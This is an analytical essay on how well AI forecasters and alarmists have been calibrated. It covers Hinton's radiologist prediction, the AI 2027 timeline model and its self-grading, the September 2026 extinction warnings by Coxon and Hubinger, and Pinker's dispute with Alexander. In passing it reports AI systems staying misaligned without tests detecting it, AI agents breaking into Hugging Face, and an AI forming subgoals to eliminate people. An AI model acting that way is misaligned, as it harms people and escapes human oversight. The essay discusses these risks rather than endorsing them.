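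A forecast can only help to settle the dispute if the two sides expect different results. Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, lists predictions that his camp shares with the much more worried forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario. Both expect that today's benchmarks will be saturated by 2028, and that AI will still fail at some routine real-world tasks in 2029 unless a strong form of AGI has arrived. If these predictions come true, both camps will look well informed, but the results won't help to show which is right about extinction.

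## Two public predictions that could be checked, on radiologists and AI 2027

Geoffrey Hinton and the AI 2027 scenario both warn that AI could kill everyone. Both have also made predictions about nearer-term events with specific dates, and enough time has passed to check many of them.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016, Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now," as quoted in Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic also quotes him as adding that it might take ten years, but that there were already plenty of radiologists. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet.

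Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the United States instead has about 10% more active radiologists than it did ten years ago and still has a shortage. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 positions, and about a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.

Radiologists started using AI, but it may have increased demand for their work. Approved tools made scans cheaper and faster, and caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Radiologists also advise other doctors and perform procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

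It is harder to say whether Hinton was also wrong about the narrower claim that AI would read scans better than radiologists, because he didn't specify which scans or how to test it. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out in Smithsonian Magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* that an AI can be more reliable on average and still make mistakes that no human would. The ten-year version of the prediction ends in November 2026, and AI clearly can't do a radiologist's whole job.

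The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training people. He considers the prediction within Hinton's expertise but says the advice depended on many things outside it. The advice was also more dangerous. A radiology residency often takes five or six years, so if hospitals had stopped admitting trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have run out by about 2022, and restarting it would have taken just as long. Hospitals ignored him, but the physician who wrote the New Republic article knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

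### How he explains the error

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. These qualifications make his prediction easier to defend, but not his advice to stop training radiologists, who would still be needed if AI took over only part of their job.

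He was more candid a year later, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), where he called it "a bad prediction". He had overlooked that cheaper readings would lead to more scans. He had also based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't particularly like people and spent his working day interpreting scans.

Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he no longer gives a date, so the prediction can't be proved wrong. In the same interview he predicted that AI would replace everyone who works in call centres, because cheaper service won't create much more demand. The interviewer replied that companies use AI for simple requests and let their staff spend longer on difficult ones. Hinton may again be mistakenly treating one task as the whole job.

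### What the miss says about his warnings of extinction

One wrong prediction is too little evidence to judge anyone's calibration, and people remember Hinton's prediction about radiologists partly because it was so wrong. Someone who asked on a forum for his AI-related predictions knew of only that one.

Hinton was most accurate about the technology and least accurate about how hospitals, insurers and patients would respond to it. Whether people lose control of AI also depends on what companies, governments and armies do, so listeners have good reason to discount his confidence about that risk, and to discount his job forecasts even more.

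That doesn't make extinction unlikely. Insurance rules slowed the adoption of AI in hospitals because hospitals obey them, which is no reassurance about an AI that nobody controls. Hinton is also much less sure about extinction. He called the replacement of radiologists obvious, but he calls probabilities of extinction a wild guess. Prominent sceptics, including Steven Pinker, have also made wrong predictions, and listeners should discount their confidence by the same rule.

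### A story set in 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo had a better record than most when he published AI 2027 in April 2025. In 2021 he had forecast the years up to 2026. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, calls that forecast a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the four years that followed. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel, AI 2027, with Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others. In the sequel, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do.

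The authors didn't think superintelligence was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland and his co-author Thomas Larsen both had medians of 2031. They also knew that such a detailed story was unlikely to come true as written. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about one time in nine.

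The year 2027 was the mode, or single most likely year, which can be years away from the median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 45% later or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) correctly points out that they had compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. But it also admits that the forecasters hadn't displayed their medians prominently, and they had put 2027 in the original title.

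The same post lists their past medians for AGI, here meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024, first draft begun | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

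The last row is approximate, because the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half. They moved mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than the project expected. In August, the project again reported slightly earlier dates.

Good forecasters revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, but they shouldn't be able to guess which way their next revision will go. Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests that he was slow to take in the evidence, although five revisions are too few to be sure.

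### The criticism of the timeline model

*AI 2027* came with a computer model that estimated when AI would be able to take over the coding at an AI company. The model was meant to show that 2027 was plausible. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) went through the code and found problems with both versions of the model.

The simpler version starts from METR's 80% time horizon, then about 15 minutes, and extends it until it reaches a level that the forecaster considers sufficient, which for Lifland was ten years. The authors gave about 40% of the weight to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for all the doublings together is:

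4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore doubles infinitely many times in less than four years and becomes infinite. The date when this happens is the same for any starting time horizon, even that of an AI that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond.

titotal acknowledges that a formula can be useful for a few years even if it eventually breaks down. But AI 2027 had little evidence for this curve, and it treated the 10% as exactly known even though the result depends heavily on that number. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data about equally well. By 2030, one predicts an infinite time horizon and the other predicts a horizon of a few months.

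The forecasters preferred their second version, which was supposed to draw on scores from RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. But the code used a date for AI mastering RE-Bench that they had chosen themselves, and that date differed substantially from the one their published curve suggested. They had also shared a graph as their prediction, though it didn't come from the model.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He and Kokotajlo then agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve, and promised titotal a $500 reward. A revised model, which treated the 10% as uncertain, gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders. Lifland moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of the corrections. But both men stood by their claim that superhuman coders by 2027 were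 a serious possibility, and argued that forecasters have to use intuition where data are missing. Using intuition there is reasonable, but it makes the model mostly a record of what they believed, even though its 300 lines of code make it look like more than that.

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on the revenue of AI companies. All three methods give similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this as some reason for more confidence, but it is a weak one, because the same few people chose the numbers for all three and admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards what they already believed.

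### Sixty-five per cent of the pace

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They concluded that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as AI agents that are impressive but unreliable, seemed on pace to them.

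OpenAI's valuation shows how such a percentage works. It was $300 billion when the story came out in April 2025. In the story the leading company reaches $500 billion that June, but OpenAI was only there in October. The simplest calculation divides the two months the story allowed by the six months it really took, which gives a pace of 33%. The choice of starting date matters a lot, though. Counting from January 2025, the same two dates give five months out of nine, or 56%. (This is a simplified version of the calculation, not the authors' own formula.)

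If events moved at 65% of the predicted pace, something that AI 2027 places 20 months after publication would happen about 31 months after publication. At 75% of the pace, it would happen after about 27 months.

The overall grade also depends on how the graders combine the results. They first averaged within categories, such as compute (the computing power available to AI companies) and revenue, and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66%. Counting all 15 predictions equally would have given 75 to 84%, largely because seven of them concerned compute, where growth was mostly on pace. They preferred the first method, even though it made them look worse, for the sensible reason that compute is a weaker guide to what AI can do than the other measures are.

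They graded themselves more leniently on METR's time horizon. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of their April 2025 model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but only 66% as fast as on the graph they had shared. They report both figures and call the graph an error. But readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 66% is the fairer grade for their public prediction.

In August 2026 they raised the overall figure to between 70 and 90%. They had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was among their worst misses. AI 2027 predicted that AI would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, but the best real score was 74.5%. They also dropped compute predictions for late 2025, which may have lowered the figure. An outsider therefore can't easily tell how much of the increase reflects faster progress.

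The authors did not always grade themselves generously. They scored very low on how much AI was speeding up research, mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was already doing so in early 2025, as one of the graders explained in a comment at Second Thoughts. The August update also lists clear misses. In the story, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 and the leading company secures itself against criminal hackers, and neither seems to have happened. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, although they wonder whether they picked the wrong survey to measure it.

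Grading by "percentage of pace" also assumes that the world is following the scenario's path, only more slowly. Revenue and test scores might still come out at 75% if AI were developing in a different direction, and an independent grader would probably check for that first. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a wider group of forecasters, but Epoch co-wrote it with the AI Futures Project.

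### What the two camps agreed on

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. In July 2025, Kapoor and Larsen, who belongs to the AI 2027 camp, attended a two-day workshop meant to find strong disagreements between the two camps about the next few years. To their surprise, none emerged. That November, the camps published their shared views with Nicholas Carlini, who had written the first draft, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

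| Shared prediction | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|
| Until strong AGI exists, AI will spread gradually and people will move to tasks it can't do | how long that period will last |
| If strong AGI arrives within ten years, life will not be normal | whether it is likely to |
| AI will probably master most existing benchmarks within a few years, possibly by 2027 or 2028 | how much this says about real work |
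| At the end of 2029 AI may still be unreliable at simple tasks such as booking a flight | how soon developers will fix this |
| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and in early 2029 most people will still have jobs and AI won't independently discover new science | the AI 2027 authors agreed "only barely" |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | whether something far bigger soon follows |
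| AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often without tests detecting it | whether other controls would be enough for strong AGI |

The camps also agreed on several policies, including independent audits, whistleblower protections and a ban on letting current AI control critical systems. Governments can adopt these measures without first deciding who is right about superintelligence.

Several of the shared predictions are too cautious to score as forecasts. For example, no outcome could disprove the prediction that AI "may" still fail to book flights in 2029.

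The camps do disagree about one observable event. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's earlier reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI 2027 side expected AI to start improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a loop would lead to superintelligence, but they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if one occurs.

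### Accountability without a score for extinction

AI 2027 came with published code and dates, so a critic working in his spare time could find mistakes that hundreds of earlier reviewers had apparently missed or let pass, and the forecasters had to answer him. Nobody could have done this with Hinton's remark, which came with no method. But almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks, and far fewer are likely to have read the corrections. The forecasters also faced no penalty beyond embarrassment. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton’s wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* similarly says that few AI researchers are ever held accountable for bad predictions.

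None of the grades is about extinction. AI 2027 has two endings, and humanity survives in one of them, so the scenario covers either outcome. The grades mostly measure how fast AI is improving, but an extinction estimate also needs the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. Suppose someone sees good grades and raises their estimate of the chance of superintelligence by 2035 from 20% to 60%. If experts' estimates of the chance that it would then kill everyone range from 1% to 50%, the overall risk still lies anywhere between 0.6% and 30%.

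Progress on the second half is hard to grade. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* noticed that it could score benchmarks and revenue rigorously, but not claims that a model is aligned, since nobody can check those until something goes wrong.

Even the dates will be harder to score from now on. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer, because the authors had disagreed about whether to allow for government intervention. But if a government or a company slows AI down and 2030 passes without AGI, the authors can say that their forecast never applied.

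## The warnings by Anthropic researchers in September 2026

In September 2026, a resignation thread on X got about 150 million views in two days. Unlike AI 2027, the thread included no model, code or scenario.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, posted a warning on Tuesday 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, for about three years, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

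Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic backed him the same night, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI pursue the goals people intend (alignment science), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and estimated the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on overseeing AI systems, posted a longer thread in a personal capacity.

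On Wednesday Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board and safety committee that day, wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". The former British minister Darren Jones called for a new international treaty on AI and cited Hubinger, according to Gaydio. The British government was calmer, and a spokesperson told CBS News that the country's AI Security Institute would keep testing the most advanced models (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

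Reactions in Washington were divided. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that by Thursday a senior Pentagon official had dismissed the warning as a doom loop. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, was inviting other senators to a briefing on what he called AI's "extraordinary dangers". On 16 September Hinton addressed a briefing for senators at the Capitol. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton thinks extinction could come about without any human wanting it, because an AI that is given a goal may work out subgoals of its own, and some of those could make it "want to get rid of people".

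X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so the 150 million views of Coxon's thread came from far fewer readers. Hubinger's reply, which contained the 10% figure, had 9.6 million views when the BBC first reported it, according to a copy of the story on MyJoyOnline. Most people who heard the figure probably heard it from a journalist. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks the thread spread further than earlier warnings partly because OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, which gave people a real case to picture. The country singer Sheryl Crow also told her followers to take Coxon seriously.

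### What each of them claimed

| Speaker | Whose view | Event | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | "the people building AI" | AI kills everyone | end of the decade | "could" |
| Hubinger | his own | AI kills everyone | within ten years | more than 10% |
| Marks | AI developers, above all senior ones | extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | next few years | "could" |
| Christiano | his own | irreversible loss of control | "very near term" | "meaningful risk" |

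Coxon's famous sentence is about what other people believe, so it could be checked without waiting until 2030, by asking the staff of AI companies. Hubinger and Marks confirmed it for their own circle, and Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, but all three had worked at the same company. Coxon's own thread also suggests that the belief is less common elsewhere. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the people building AI in general earnestly believe it could kill us all.

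The word "could" also covers a wide range of probabilities. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can use it sincerely, just as they could have sincerely signed the 22-word statement of 2023.

Coxon hedged less when he spoke for himself. He wrote that AI would "soon" be able to hack anything and revolutionise any field overnight, and that "No other human activity poses this level of danger". Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* objects that people are also fighting a war in which one side has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. The objection is fair, because comparing dangers requires an estimate of each, and Coxon gave none for AI or nuclear war.

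Hubinger gave an estimate for a specific event and period, which most signatories of open letters have not done. But ">10%" is only a lower bound, consistent with both 11% and 80%. He soon added that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from self-improving AI. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that the figure was his personal view and that Anthropic had not officially adopted it.

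His remark about the missing plan deserved more attention than his estimate of the chance of extinction. As head of alignment science at Anthropic, he knows whether the company has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and it could contradict him if he were wrong. He has studied the arguments about extinction for longer than most people, but he has no more of a track record in predicting it than anyone else.

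### From a possibility to a deadline

Coxon's "by the end of the decade" ends in 2029 or 2030, and Hubinger's "within the next decade" ends in September 2036, but Axios opened its report by saying that all three researchers had warned AI "could destroy humans this decade". If Hubinger's figure were exactly 10% and the risk were the same every year, the risk before the end of 2030 would be a little over 4%. His own figure for that period can't be worked out from his post. It might be lower still, since he fears a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, or much higher if he expects that AI soon.

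Other outlets attributed the belief to Coxon himself. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* reports him as saying that he believed AI could kill us all by the end of the decade, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* does much the same in its headline. He may well believe it, but he didn't say so in that sentence. The headline on Forlini's article says Coxon claimed that AI could kill us all "by 2030". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* also has "by 2030" in its headline, but it attributes the fear to the builders.

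*Шефът на Nvidia с прогноза за 2030*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, presents the possibility of human extinction as a prediction. It describes a hysteria that humanity's death from AI "is coming" in 2030, then quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who puts the chance of the world ending by then at 0%. It leaves out that Coxon had reported a fear and that Hubinger's number covered the ten years to 2036.

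The BBC corrected itself on a similar point. An early version of its story said "there is" a greater than 10% chance, as if someone had measured it. A later version, which MyJoyOnline also copied, said Hubinger "believes there is" such a chance. Gaydio kept the earlier wording.

Semafor quotes Christiano as warning that "Most people could die", but leaves out the two conditions he put before it. As Axios shows, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that if this happens, most people could die. Newspapers had been just as careless with his separate estimates in 2023.

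Coxon shares the blame with journalists, because he described a different event in each interview. He told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now, since current models aren't intelligent enough. He told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", and he told WIRED that his colleagues saw the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". These statements can all be true, since companies might make the fateful decisions in 2027 and lose control soon afterwards, and everyone might die some years later. But a viewer who sees only one of the interviews will hear only one date, and could easily take it as the date for the end of the world.

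### Hinton's 10%

Hinton has given a number for the danger from AI many times, and has played the number down nearly as often.

| Occasion | Event | Period | Figure | His description of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS, March 2023 | AI wipes out humanity | none given | between 0 and 100% | "not inconceivable" |
| Television interview, 2025 | AI takes control | none given | 10 to 20% | "wild guess" |
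| Interview with Nicholas Thompson | catastrophic harm | 20 years | 20% | "gut feelings" |
| BBC, 9 September 2026 | AI kills everyone | a decade | 10% | "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| NDTV, September 2026 | catastrophic harm | none given | 10 to 20% | "gut feeling" |
| The Guardian, October 2026 | extinction | coming decades | 10 to 20% | not a prediction |

Hinton was laughing when he gave the first answer, according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, a post written because news articles were quoting the phrase without its context.

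Hinton's figure hardly changes from 2025 on, but the event and the period it refers to do. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on the Guardian interview, says that he had already put the chance of a catastrophe at about 10% in 2023. But an earlier 凤凰网 article, which mistakenly attributes Hubinger's estimate to Coxon, quotes Hinton as telling the BBC that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. If so, his estimate for the next ten years must have risen a great deal since he thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, a change that the figure alone doesn't show.

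Hinton also told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just making a wild guess". This is consistent with his calling Hubinger's guess "not unreasonable". According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he told the BBC in one answer that 10% seemed not unreasonable to him but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." An estimate is both a wild guess and not unreasonable if the evidence neither rules it out nor favours it over other numbers. By that test, 3% and 30% are also not unreasonable, and Hinton would probably agree.

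The wild guess is harder to reconcile with Hinton's remark in the same interview that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it is unclear how he knows that 1% is too low. The best defence is that he was objecting to the assumption, because he sees no reason to be confident enough to plan on 1%. But ignorance doesn't make 10% a safe default. In 2025 he had also claimed that the chance of a takeover is more than 1% and less than 99%, and that "Pretty much all the experts can agree on that", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Experts don't agree on that, since a quarter of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power at 1% or less.

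The qualification was immediately lost on television. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked Hinton whether he had really just said that 10% wasn't unreasonable. "Yes," said Hinton. "Wow… oh my God," said Derbyshire, and *Newsnight* quoted those lines when it posted the interview on X. Hinton had only declined to rule out Hubinger's number and had done no separate calculation that could have confirmed it, but "not unreasonable" from a Nobel laureate sounds like a second opinion that confirms the first.

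Huang criticized Hinton's 10 to 20% estimate on Ezra Klein's podcast, saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'*, 2026). He is right about that, and Hinton had more or less conceded it in September, when he told NDTV that the figure was more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate (NDTV Profit, *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*). But Huang's own estimate of 0% is no more scientific, and it leaves no room for error.

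In October, Hinton told The Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He said that if someone tells you a car has a 10% chance of rolling over, you don't get in. This comparison works only if the number is roughly right, so Hinton can't also treat his figure as a mere sign of seriousness. Nobody would get into a car with a 1% chance of rolling over either, so his point would hold even if his figure were ten times too high. But it would fail if the true figure were one in 15 million, because people accept greater risks than that whenever they drive.

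Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, which reports the interview with Thompson, kept the words "gut feelings" next to the 20% figure. A reporter can do little more than that. Axios explains that inside AI companies a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but people outside them take it to mean one in ten.

### Whether it is worse to say too little

Stephen Schneider worried about scientists who leave out their doubts to get on television. Coxon accuses AI companies of the opposite. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he hears "the same people express fear privately".

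If that is true, it is a serious breach. An executive who tells colleagues the risk is 20% and tells a newspaper it is 2% has understated his estimate by a factor of ten, and the public cannot correct it. Governments rely partly on the people who know the technology best when deciding how much to spend on a danger, and understatement misleads them as much as exaggeration does, even if it sounds more responsible.

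Nate Soares had made the general case in a 2025 essay calling for courage. He argued that people who believe AI may kill everyone should say so plainly and often, without seeming embarrassed, because listeners notice embarrassment and take the danger less seriously. He is right that they should speak plainly and often, for the reason just given. But his advice about embarrassment is advice on persuasion, and it would work equally well for someone who is mistaken. An expert should sound as sure as she is. For Soares that means very sure, but a researcher who thinks the risk is 5% and has little confidence in that figure should sound hesitant.

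Coxon's evidence for the charge is thin. He names nobody, and several leaders have said alarming things in public. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Coxon himself said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that serious leaders in the industry are "on record" about the potential for human extinction. He may still be right about many others. Axios' reporters had talked for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI and found them increasingly "spooked". But what people say privately isn't always their considered view. A researcher may sound terrified to a friend after a bad week, then think it over and honestly give a lower estimate of the risk.

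Hinton feels the duty too. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* quotes him saying in a documentary that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he has to use it to the full for this cause. Using his reputation this way is admirable if the warning is sound, but it is also why he needs to label his gut feelings more clearly than other people need to.

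### Whether it is worse to say too much

Forlini, a technology reporter, thinks Coxon's post was more likely to produce anxiety than change. She writes that he shared no emails or screenshots and named no project that could be shut down or leader who should resign. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected "terrible policy" to result. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, since he revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't public.

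Krietzberg is right, although an Axios headline had called Coxon a whistleblower. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that it would have to, because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". So when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he meant that taking part in the race is itself irresponsible. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* makes the similar point that Coxon never called the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure it is under. Readers can judge this argument without leaked emails. Nobody had to leak the most damaging fact in the episode, that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, because Hubinger posted it under his own name.

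It is less reasonable to demand a remedy from people who warn of a danger than to demand evidence. Forlini says that Coxon suggested no new legislation, but Coxon did raise the possibility of "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" and urged researchers inside the companies to call for different conditions. Even if he had proposed nothing, someone who gives a warning has to say specifically what the danger is, but doesn't have to know how to fix it. Coxon said only in general terms that AI would become superhuman and gain "real power and resources", and the BBC noted that Hubinger didn't explain how AI might wipe people out. Of the three men, Hinton came closest to specifying the danger. He told the BBC that AI could design biological and computer viruses, carry out cyberattacks, or cause chaos just by talking to people.

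Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects in particular to the 10% figure. He argues that when a company's "alignment science lead" says 10%, most people without a technical background assume it is an expert estimate, although no established field has a record of predicting extinction from AI. He links to the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who thinks it irresponsible of technologists to spread fear like this. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was also more shocked by Hubinger's reply than by the resignation. He writes that former employees have made such claims before, and remembers hearing in 2023 about one from OpenAI who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That prediction was wrong, which is a reason not to take an insider's certainty at face value.

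Gold is right about how people hear the number, but omitting it, as he suggests, would leave them worse off. Hubinger would have written only that AI "could" kill all humans, and readers would have had to guess whether he meant one in ten or one in a million. The word "personally" also made clear that the estimate was his own. But he did not explain in the post why he chose 10% over 1%, or what would make him change the estimate. Two or three pages published alongside the post could have covered both, and researchers who believe that their own work may kill everyone can be expected to write them.

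Coxon handled his conflicts of interest better than he supported his claims. He resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. This answers at least part of the suspicion that some of the messaging was marketing, which the computer scientist Wendy Hall voiced in PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). He still holds shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly. Forlini credits him for the sacrifice and for making it easier for other researchers to speak. She also suspects his vagueness may have helped, because people who see a colleague speak up without documents may feel less need to have their own.

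### Higher numbers and nearer dates

In later interviews, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. By Coxon's standard, anyone who believes that is obliged to say it. By Gold's standard, Irving's estimate is worse than Hubinger's post because it is a larger number based on the same kind of intuition. Its one advantage is that survival would be stronger evidence against it than against a lower estimate. If Irving's estimate and a 10% estimate covered the same ten years and humanity survived them, the odds would shift towards the lower estimate by a factor of 1.8. For estimates of 10% and 1%, the shift would be a factor of only 1.1.

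Some of the autumn's claims will be easier to check than others. Coxon's remark that things "could" be out of control by the end of 2027 can't be proved wrong, whatever happens. Hinton went further when he spoke to The Guardian before a screening of the documentary. He compared the attack on Hugging Face to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and warned of a much larger incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary failure of financial or energy systems. Știrile ProTV's opening paragraph says AI "could" cause such an incident, but a subheading quotes him as saying "we will see a Chernobyl". If he meant "will", the prediction fails unless an incident of that size happens by the end of 2027.

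## Steven Pinker, Scott Alexander and the duties of sceptics

People who reject warnings of extinction also reach a large public. One of the best known is Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who writes popular books on language and human progress. He has doubted in print since *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that AI threatens humanity's existence. On 20 September 2026, twelve days after Coxon resigned, Scott Alexander challenged him on X to a public debate. Alexander co-wrote AI 2027, but he is a psychiatrist and blogger, so neither man is an AI researcher.

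### From a challenge on X to a 52-minute essay

Alexander wrote that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position against someone who would push back. In a second post that day, he accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they do not belong in the conversation.

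Pinker (2026) declined the debate six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He argued that debates with an audience vote force a complex issue into two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who happens to be in the room. He apologised for any inadvertent offence, called Alexander's integrity inspiring and said he had never publicly disagreed with him. But he stood by his view that most extinction scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which therefore uses human bodies as raw material.

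Of the letter's arguments, Pinker has defended the one about intelligence longest. He denies that intelligence is a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. He also thinks the paperclip story confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate.

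Alexander replied with an open letter of his own that called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". He argued that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be smarter still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of the human level. He cited research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores, so models that are good at one thing tend to be good at the rest. He also recalled a joke paper from 2017 claiming that machines can never be larger than humans because every object is big in some ways and small in others, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

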